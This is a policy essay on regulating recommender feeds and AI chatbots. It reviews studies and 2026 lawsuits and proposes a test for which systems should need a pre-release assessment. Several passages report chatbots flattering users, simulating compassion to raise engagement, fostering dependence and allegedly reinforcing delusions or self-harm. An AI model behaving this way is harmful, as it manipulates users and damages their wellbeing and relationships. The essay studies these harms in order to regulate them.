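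Ordinary assistants may affect loneliness too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the control group, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and increased in-person contact by 0.18 SD. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Mood and working hours did not change.

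There are reasons for caution about this result. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. The people who depend most on AI probably turned down the offer.

Heavy chatbot use goes together with loneliness, but it is unclear which causes the other. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of topic. Those who chatted for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even allowing for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Loneliness fell slightly across the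 whole sample, but nobody went without a chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether using one caused the fall.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but the study did not assign users to have a companion, and nearly two thirds of the original group did not respond to the follow-up.

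*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about dependence because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. They altered a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with people who used the colder versions, those who used the warmer ones were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional health was no different. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, not much warmer than a typical model released in 2025. Whether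 the model could remember earlier chats made little difference.

About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one additional person developed the pattern. This pattern is an early warning sign rather than a diagnosis. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment or behavioural addiction to robots or chatbots.

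### Flattery

A single flattering conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. After eight turns, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

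*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Participants who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

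In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Letting users choose their chatbot's personality would therefore probably not solve the problem.

### Why the results differ

Some effects fade and others take time to develop. Most of the persuasion in the political studies had faded after a month. People who talked to Kirk's warmer chatbots every weekday were more interested in AI companionship after a month, but people who talked to them only once were not. A one-day test would therefore overstate effects that fade and miss effects that develop slowly. None of the randomised trials described here lasted much longer than three months, so they provide little evidence about people who have used a feed or a companion for years.

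Participants also differ from the public. They volunteer, often for money, and many studies require them to install tracking software. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey.

People's reported feelings may not match their behaviour. In the three-week flattery trial, participants became less satisfied with other people but spent no less time with them. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants in a study by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed a chatbot's advice after 20-minute conversations about health, careers or relationships.

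Trials can also be too small to detect rare and serious harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 5,000. It would harm 10,000 people if 50 million used it, but a trial of 1,000 people would have only an 18% chance of including anyone it harms. Researchers could look for vulnerable groups in advance, but they may guess wrong about who is vulnerable. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have a greater effect on people with weaker social ties.

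The hardest effects to measure are those that appear only when everyone is exposed. If a feed rewards angry posts, people who want an audience will write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those posts too. A trial that randomises individual users measures only the difference between the two groups, so it cannot determine whether the algorithm has made the whole platform angrier, and it could find no difference even if the algorithm had. Milli and colleagues raise this as a limit of their own study and of the 2020 experiments.

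### Established, plausible and missing effects

Ranking for engagement changes what people see and usually keeps them on the platform longer. Experiments have also shown that feeds can shift some political views and feelings within weeks, that chatbots can change political opinions and reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that flattery makes people surer of themselves in a conflict. These are average effects under experimental conditions, and the evidence about X's algorithm comes from a single summer.

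It is plausible, though the evidence is thinner, that warm chatbots make some people dependent on them and that everyday assistants replace some contact with other people. Engagement ranking has plausibly also changed what people post, which would affect even users who never see a ranked feed.

Researchers have not found that a platform's own ranking algorithm changes party loyalty or affective polarisation. They have also not found that a month of conversation with a warm chatbot damages the average person's mental health, or that general-purpose chatbots have lasting mental health benefits. No experiment described here shows that a feed or chatbot has decided an election.

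The Swedish condition that a system "demonstrably" shapes behaviour at scale is therefore easier to meet than one that requires demonstrable harm. The evidence gives regulators good reason to make firms measure their systems' effects, particularly on the rare users and over the long periods that academic trials miss. It is a weaker basis for banning a product until its maker has proved it safe.

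## Rules before release compared with liability afterwards

Governments can let firms release systems without a government examination, allow people who are harmed to sue, and rely on the threat of damages to make firms careful. American states have mostly used lawsuits so far, and the trials of 2026 provide the first substantial evidence of how well they work.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between safety rules and liability depends on whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it might never be sued, and how much each method costs to run. Liability works better when a firm understands its own risks and expects to pay for the harm, while rules work better when victims will not sue or cannot collect. Shavell concludes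 that existing law broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

A short formula captures the two ways in which liability can fail. If a system has a probability p of causing harm worth H, the expected harm is pH. But the firm expects to pay only

p × q × min(H, W)

where q is the chance that victims sue and win, and W is everything the firm owns. When q is low or W is less than H, the firm will skip precautions that are worth their cost to society.

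### A feed and a companion

Suppose a feed causes each of its 50 million users to lose sleep worth $2 a year. The total harm is $100 million, but hardly anyone sues over $2. If victims recover 1% of their losses, the firm pays $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million on a change that would prevent all the harm.

A small AI companion firm could have the opposite problem. Say it owns $5 million and its product has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but even if every victim sued and won, the firm would expect to pay only $50,000. It would not spend $1 million on a safeguard that removed the risk.

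Large firms can pay far more, but the claims against them can also be enormous. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that suits by school districts alone could expose the social media companies to a theoretical liability of almost $400 billion (Claims Journal, 2026).

It is harder to prove that a social media feed caused harm than to prove that an AI companion did. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the state's expert in New Mexico's case against Meta, Zachary Ward, used survey data to estimate that 21% of the children with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The judge accepted this estimate over the objections of Meta's expert. It implies that about four in five of those children would have had a concern anyway. A child with no other evidence would therefore struggle to meet the usual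 standard in a civil suit, which is to show that social media was more likely than not the cause. A state suing over the whole population does not need to identify which children were in the 21%.

An AI companion leaves a transcript, so a bereaved family can show what it wrote. The family must still prove that the conversation caused the death, and transcripts are little help with milder harms. Few people would sue because two months with a companion had left them slightly lonelier, and many would not suspect the companion. Kaminski similarly argues that AI harms in general are difficult to litigate because they are often spread across society, hard to trace to a cause, or still only risks of future injury.

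Firms know much more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability on Shavell's question about knowledge. New Mexico obtained a 2022 internal Meta presentation, "Late Night Use", which found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. An outsider could not have calculated that figure. AI companions are even harder to observe because their conversations are private and differ between users. New York's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI for documents about user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

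A regulator who prescribed how warm an AI companion may be would therefore probably get it wrong for many users. This objection is weaker against a duty to assess, because the regulator would only choose what to measure and the firm would measure it. Liability alone can discourage firms from learning about harm, since a presentation like "Late Night Use" may later be shown to a judge.

Courts act only after someone complains, while a regulator must also read assessments of harmless products. Rules before release therefore cost more to run in a market with many small companion apps than in one with a handful of giant feeds. But mass litigation is expensive too. In New Mexico, a state with a small population, the case against a single company took a seven-week jury trial and then nearly three weeks before a judge.

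### Deciding early, with little evidence

The British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The early period can be very short. The legal scholar Kolt notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release on 30 November 2022. Infinite scroll has reached the later stage. The judge in New Mexico found that it helps make Meta's apps highly rewarding for adolescents, but would not order Meta to remove it. One reason was that competitors use it too, so a restriction on Meta alone could damage the company's business. When infinite scroll was new, a regulator would have had much less evidence,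 but far fewer businesses would have depended on it.

The dilemma is also a problem for assessment before release, because it happens when the firm knows least. Most releases, however, are changes to products that people already use. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, it had more than a year of experience with users and could have kept a holdout group without memory. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For software, this could mean releasing a feature to 1% of users and expanding only if the results are good.

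Kolt is concerned with rarer and larger harms, which the article calls *algorithmic black swans*. These are extreme events that are hard to predict but seem easy to explain afterwards, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the automated manipulation of political processes. Kolt argues that the market will not prevent them, because AI developers are racing one another and do not bear the costs their systems impose on society. In the formula, H can exceed W even for a very rich firm. Kolt therefore wants regulators to give worst-case outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits.

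This is a good argument against relying on liability alone, but it does less to support any particular assessment, because assessors cannot list events they cannot predict. Kolt responds by proposing several different kinds of regulation, so that they do not all fail together, and continued testing of new ones. Giving more weight to the worst case also has a drawback, since a regulator can imagine a catastrophe for almost any widely used system. The political example remains speculative.

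### What the social media trials achieved

Juries in two states found against Meta in March 2026, nearly 14 years after it bought Instagram. On 24 March, the New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. According to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026), the state had alleged that Meta made false statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated the sexual exploitation of children.

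A Los Angeles jury reached its verdict the next day (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). It found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

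Other test cases ended before a jury heard them. In May, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the district had sought more than $60 million and that its case was one of about 1,200 like it. In July, a 15-year-old from Florida dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, having settled with the other three companies. His lawyers cited the success of the wider litigation and his worries about a gruelling trial lasting weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Settlements and withdrawals like these are a practical reason q can be low even when a victim has a lawyer and a trial date.

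The New Mexico case produced changes to the product as well as a penalty. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to put $567 million into a five-year fund, most of it for treatment. He reduced the amount to reflect the contribution of other platforms. Meta must also limit New Mexico's under-18s to 90 hours a month across the two apps, silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors. Education Week (2026) calls the effectiveness of such measures unresolved.

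Although New Mexico had proved its case to his satisfaction, Judge Biedscheid refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithm, calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because the constitution protects speech. The court held that features used across the whole industry are a matter for legislatures and executive agencies.

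The largest result was a settlement with Meta. A group of states sued the company in 2023, alleging that it designed features that drove compulsive use by children and misled families about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not prove the allegations.

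Meta's settlement gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). They can also choose a feed without personalisation. Most obligations last ten years, and an independent auditor will check compliance. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll and that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding.

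Some critics argue that several terms of the Meta settlement would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). If they are right, the states obtained terms through litigation that they could not have imposed through legislation.

It is doubtful that the money Meta has agreed to pay will deter anyone. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), the guaranteed part is $12.1 billion over ten years, an average of about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. In October, however, a jury ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in another New Mexico case, over misleading consumers about privacy (Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*). When outcomes vary this much, a firm can hardly work out in advance how much a safer design would save it.

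### The states' cases against OpenAI

Suits over chatbots have come sooner after release. Kentucky's case against the companion service Character.AI was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT addicted minors, helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, on by default, drew users further into conversation by simulating a personal connection.

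Florida's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The state wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that in August the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards.

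The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That restriction would amount to an approval rule created through a lawsuit. A judge without a regulator's staff would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and would be deciding it for only one company.

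### Objections to early rules

Regulators can expect public blame for approving a harmful product, but they seldom hear about it when they block a good one, because the people it would have helped never find out. Critics of drug regulation have long made this point, and it also applies to helpful chatbots. If a mental health chatbot would have helped 10,000 new people a month, a six-month wait for approval would leave 60,000 people without that help.

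A duty to assess avoids most of this loss, because the firm can still launch. But a cautious firm might abandon a useful product because its assessment would look bad in court. The assessment should therefore cover benefits as well as risks, and compare the product with what users would realistically have without it. For a mental health chatbot, that might be a place on a waiting list rather than a therapist.

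Delay matters even without an approval rule, because firms change their systems constantly. A three-month assessment before each of the eight public releases of Meta's AI characters would have added two years of delay. But Meta's week-long engagement tests could also have recorded late-night use or users' failed attempts to stop. Effects that take months to develop are harder to assess. For these, comparing users with a holdout group after release is usually better than a long wait, unless the possible harm is irreversible, such as suicide.

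Fixed assessment costs favour large firms. If an assessment costs $2 million, a service with 100 million users pays two cents per user, while a start-up with 20,000 users pays $100. Incumbents may therefore welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Meta agreed to pay about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, which suggests that it values common rules highly. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to push the whole industry towards strict age verification.

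Exempting small firms would conflict with Shavell's analysis. A start-up with few assets has the least to fear from liability, and its AI companion may be just as dangerous to each user as a large firm's. A better compromise might be to require small firms to complete a short standard assessment and carry insurance. Victims could then collect from the insurer, which would have its own reasons to check the product. These requirements would still be a burden, and some start-ups might find no insurer willing to cover them.

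The most difficult objection is that firms will produce paperwork without making their products safer. A firm that assesses its own product has an interest in finding little wrong, and can later cite the assessment as evidence that it acted responsibly. Kaminski criticises lawmakers for relying so heavily on light-touch impact assessments. The European Commission's complaints about TikTok's own risk assessments suggest that this concern is realistic.

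Experts are more optimistic. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 specialists, and between 70% and 86% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that assessments before release would be effective. But only 7.9% of the sample worked in industry, and the survey does not address the paperwork objection, because its premise was that firms would carry out the measures well under competent regulators. It also covered general-purpose models and dangers such as biological weapons, so it is indirect evidence about feeds and companions.

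### Using the assessment in court

Rules and liability can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little to set the right standard for every firm, and liability is too weak when firms can escape suit or cannot pay. A regulator can set a minimum that every firm must meet, and the threat of damages can then lead the more dangerous firms to do more. Kaminski likewise thinks good risk regulation should include some liability.

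For a feed, the law could require the firm to measure late-night use among minors before release, keep a holdout group afterwards, and preserve the results. If parents or a state later sued, the court could compare similar teenagers with and without the feature. This would be much better evidence of cause than a survey, though it could not establish what happened to any one child. A firm that had seen the harm and launched without mitigation would find it hard to claim it did not know. If a firm had failed to measure, the court could presume that the results would have been unfavourable.

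This would make dishonest assessments risky for firms, but it could also discourage them from writing honest ones. Firms might send research through their lawyers to keep it confidential. Meta's new auditor will see only data that is not legally privileged, and the judge in the states' case raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The law would therefore have to specify which measurements firms must make and exclude the results from privilege.

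Courts could reduce penalties for firms that reported a problem early and fixed it, but they should not grant full immunity. A chatbot that harms only a few susceptible users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could pass every test the regulator required. A firm that remains liable for such harm will have more reason to look for problems the tests miss.

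## Deciding which systems the duty covers

A law requiring firms to measure late-night use before release would have to specify which firms it covers. Hardly anyone wants an assessment of every app that sorts a list, so legislators need a rule that identifies the feeds and chatbots worth examining. They could base this rule on the number of users, the type of function, the system's objective, its measured influence or the vulnerability of its users. EU law already uses versions of most of these criteria.

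### Number of users

The Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Counting users suits population-level effects because a small change in behaviour matters more when more people make it. The regulator can also apply the threshold without proving anything about a service's influence, much as financial regulators can designate a bank as systemically important partly because of its size.

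Firms supply their own user counts. The Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the method used to calculate them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million above the threshold.

A firm that close to the threshold has a lot of money at stake. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform up to €260 million a year. That would be almost €6 per user for a service with 45 million users. The firm might split its service into separate apps or leave some users out of the count. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both challenged their designations in court. Zalando wanted to count only customers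 who had seen goods from outside sellers. The EU's General Court ruled against it in 2025 because it could not tell those customers apart from the rest.

A threshold based on the number of users excludes small services with heavy use. If an AI companion has 2 million users and each spends an extra two hours a day with it, the total is 4 million extra hours a day. A feed that adds four minutes a day for each of 45 million people adds only 3 million. A user count also can't be used for assessment before release, since a new service has no users yet. Legislators could use forecasts instead, but firms would have a reason to forecast low.

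The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets a threshold that a firm can check before release. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

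Computing power is a poor guide to behavioural influence, however. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to encourage harmful habits. Meta originally trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the original training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. A firm that builds an AI companion on another company's model can also leave these duties largely with the supplier. A recommender that only ranks videos is not a general-purpose model, however much computing power went into it.

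### Type of function

Legislators can instead list the kinds of system that worry them. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to suggest posts and videos made by users, but the final Act left these systems out.

Parliament's version would have covered TikTok's feed. It would not have covered a shop's product recommendations, because it applied only to content made by users, or a new video app until that app had 45 million users. The listing arguably duplicated the DSA, which already required the same platforms to assess their recommenders. That overlap is a reason to avoid extra paperwork, but it does not show that feeds are low-risk.

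A list of covered product types is clear, but it goes out of date quickly. A firm can also avoid the duty by moving a function into a type of product that isn't listed, for example by having a chatbot suggest videos. The EU's Digital Services Act had no category for chatbots when legislators wrote it, and the Commission has had to fit ChatGPT into one of the existing categories.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

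ChatGPT's search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months (Search Engine Land). That was just under the threshold. By September the average was 120.4 million, and in October the Commission confirmed that it had begun an assessment (Euronews, 2025). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, based on a declared figure of about 159.1 million monthly users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

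The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. The media law researcher Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers this defensible because the definition does not require a list of links and many people do use chatbots to search. Mast also takes the word "hybrid" as a sign that the Commission found the classification difficult, and expects other chatbots with search functions to be covered once they have enough users. The legal scholar Joan Barata had objected before the decision that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does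 That Mean*.

The EU called ChatGPT a search engine rather than a platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it is both. Paying users can build their own versions, called custom GPTs, and publish them for any registered user, which resembles posting on a platform. But platform law generally shields a company from liability for material that its users upload. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label could have implied that a model's own output is content from someone else.

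Counting the users of a hybrid is also difficult. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that people no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of queries that trigger a search, and would count every ChatGPT user. Whether to count all users or only search users made no difference for ChatGPT, whose search users alone were three and a half times the threshold. But an assistant with 60 million EU users, of whom only 30 million received a searched answer in a given month, would reach the threshold only if all its users were counted.

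A bigger uncertainty is whether the new duties apply to ordinary chat. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that a request for the names of election candidates should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. There are precedents for a narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, and designated WhatsApp based on the number of people using its Channels feature.

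However, the DSA requires a firm to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say that chat arguably counts as one of these, and that even if it does not, OpenAI must still examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Including chat makes more practical sense. Snapchat's private messages are separate from its public posts, but ChatGPT can answer one question from the web and the next from memory in the same conversation. Most of the measured effects of chatbots, such as changed political opinions and greater certainty in a quarrel, also came from conversation, so an assessment confined to search would leave out nearly all of them. The question should still be treated as open, because the Commission had not published its full decision by 2 September, when Mast commented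 on it.

Classifying a chatbot as a search engine also brings duties that are awkward to apply to it. For example, the DSA entitles users to a recommender option that does not rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory might satisfy this, but notes that a user can reveal a job, an illness and a political view within one conversation, and the chatbot will still tailor its answers to those details.

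Reports differ on when the duties begin. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) give the end of November, while PPC Land gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is the end of December, so the November date looks like a mistake. OpenAI's first full assessment will therefore be due more than two years after it launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024.

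### The system's objective

A firm knows its system's objective before the system has any users, so a rule for systems built to increase viewing time would apply to a new video app on its first day, however small the company.

The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. This would cover a chatbot that a campaign built to win over undecided voters. X's feed has a measured effect on political views, but the list would not cover it if the company only wanted to raise engagement.

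A system's objective can also make it look more or less risky than it is. An app that trains its reminders to bring people back to their Spanish lessons has the same objective as a compulsive game. Training a system to predict people accurately can reward it for steering their behaviour, even though the objective sounds harmless.

The easiest way to avoid such a rule is to rename the objective. A firm could replace viewing time with a "satisfaction score" that another model predicts from viewing time. Or it could train the feed on what users say they want, run A/B tests on several versions, and release the one people watch longest. The legal definition would therefore have to include both the reward in the training code and the measurements managers use to decide what to release.

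### Measured influence

A law could instead cover only systems that have measurably changed behaviour. One measure is performative power, the largest average change a firm could cause across its users. China's rules use a looser criterion, a service's capacity to sway opinion or mobilise the public. A rule based on measured influence would cover a feed that delays users' bedtimes, regardless of what its engineers intended.

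The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which took effect in February 2025, shows how many conditions such a rule can set. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, whether that is their purpose or only their effect. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

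A feed that reduces each user's sleep by three minutes would probably meet none of these conditions. It need not deceive anyone, and losing three minutes of sleep does not significantly harm any one person. Kommerskollegium concludes that the ban leaves the cumulative influence of lawful systems largely outside the Act. This limit may be right for a ban, which should be narrow, but a duty to investigate can reasonably start from weaker evidence.

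Firms could also stay under a measured threshold by choosing a convenient baseline, such as the previous version. Suppose the law covers any update that adds more than 2% to viewing time. Ten updates that each add 1% would all fall outside the law, although together they add about 10.5%. A firm that measured nothing would also avoid the duty, unless the law required it to measure.

### Vulnerable users

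The AI Act separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and is at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Using vulnerability to decide who must carry out an assessment has the advantage of covering small products, such as a chatbot for ten-year-olds or an AI companion that a start-up markets to widows and widowers.

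A duty that covered only systems for people known to be vulnerable would miss people whose vulnerability nobody has noticed, such as the susceptible 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Vulnerability also comes and goes. Someone who uses a general assistant for spreadsheets may rely on it quite differently in the month after a divorce.

If the duty applied only to systems with vulnerable users, a firm could avoid it by declaring its product suitable only for adults and never checking who uses it. The duty would have to depend on who actually uses the product, and finding that out may mean collecting ages or health details that users would rather keep private. Vulnerability probably works better as a reason to lower another threshold than as the only test.

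### The problem with "demonstrably"

Kommerskollegium would consider advance assessment for systems "whose objective functions demonstrably shape behaviour at scale". Read strictly, this test is circular. The best proof that a system shapes behaviour is an experiment on its users, and a system usually has no users until it is released. A firm could say before launch that no effect on behaviour had been demonstrated, launch without an assessment, and then decide whether to look for evidence. The phrase "at scale" causes the same problem, because a new product is not yet widely used.

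It is easier to decide whether the duty covers an update, because the existing version already provides evidence of how the system affects behaviour. TikTok does not need to show again that its feed holds attention each time an engineer adjusts it. Results from similar products could also count as evidence. Neither kind of evidence would have helped much with a new kind of product, such as the first AI companion that remembered its users.

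One option is to presume that a system influences behaviour if it optimises for certain objectives, such as viewing time. The assessment would then examine how large the effect will be and whether it will hurt anyone, since the objective does not show either. The Swedish wording is compatible with this approach because it refers to objective functions and requires that population-level effects be "foreseeable". The AI Act's computing threshold already creates a presumption that a firm can contest.

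Firms hold nearly all the data, and one that fails to rebut the presumption has to carry out an assessment, but does not have to pay a fine or withdraw the product. Both points weaken the objection that firms would have to prove their innocence. If the presumption was wrong, the firm has paid for an unnecessary study, which could still be serious for a small company.

### An illustrative two-step test

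The following test is an illustration. No legislature has adopted it, and the numbers are arbitrary.

1. *Presumption.* A firm must assess a system if it trains the system, or chooses between versions of it, to increase use, purchases, user approval or support for an opinion, and expects at least 5 million monthly users within a year. The figure falls to 500,000 for AI companions and for products that many children use.
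2. *Rebuttal.* The firm escapes the duty, for the whole system or for some of its functions, if it shows that the system changes behaviour very little or only in the way the user asked for. For time spent, "very little" means less than two minutes a day compared with a baseline that the law sets.

A rebuttal would require the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect to lie below two minutes. A trial that found no effect would not be enough, since a small trial can easily miss a large effect. An estimate of one minute would pass with a margin of error of half a minute, but not with a margin of three minutes. If daily use has a standard deviation of an hour, a firm would need about 28,000 people in each group to measure the effect to within a minute. A large platform could do this easily, but a start-up would more often have to rely on evidence from similar products or carry out the assessment.

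The law would have to permit a limited trial before the duty applied, or the rebuttal would be circular too. The trial would be narrower than a full assessment because it would establish only whether behaviour changes, not who suffers or what the firm should do about it.

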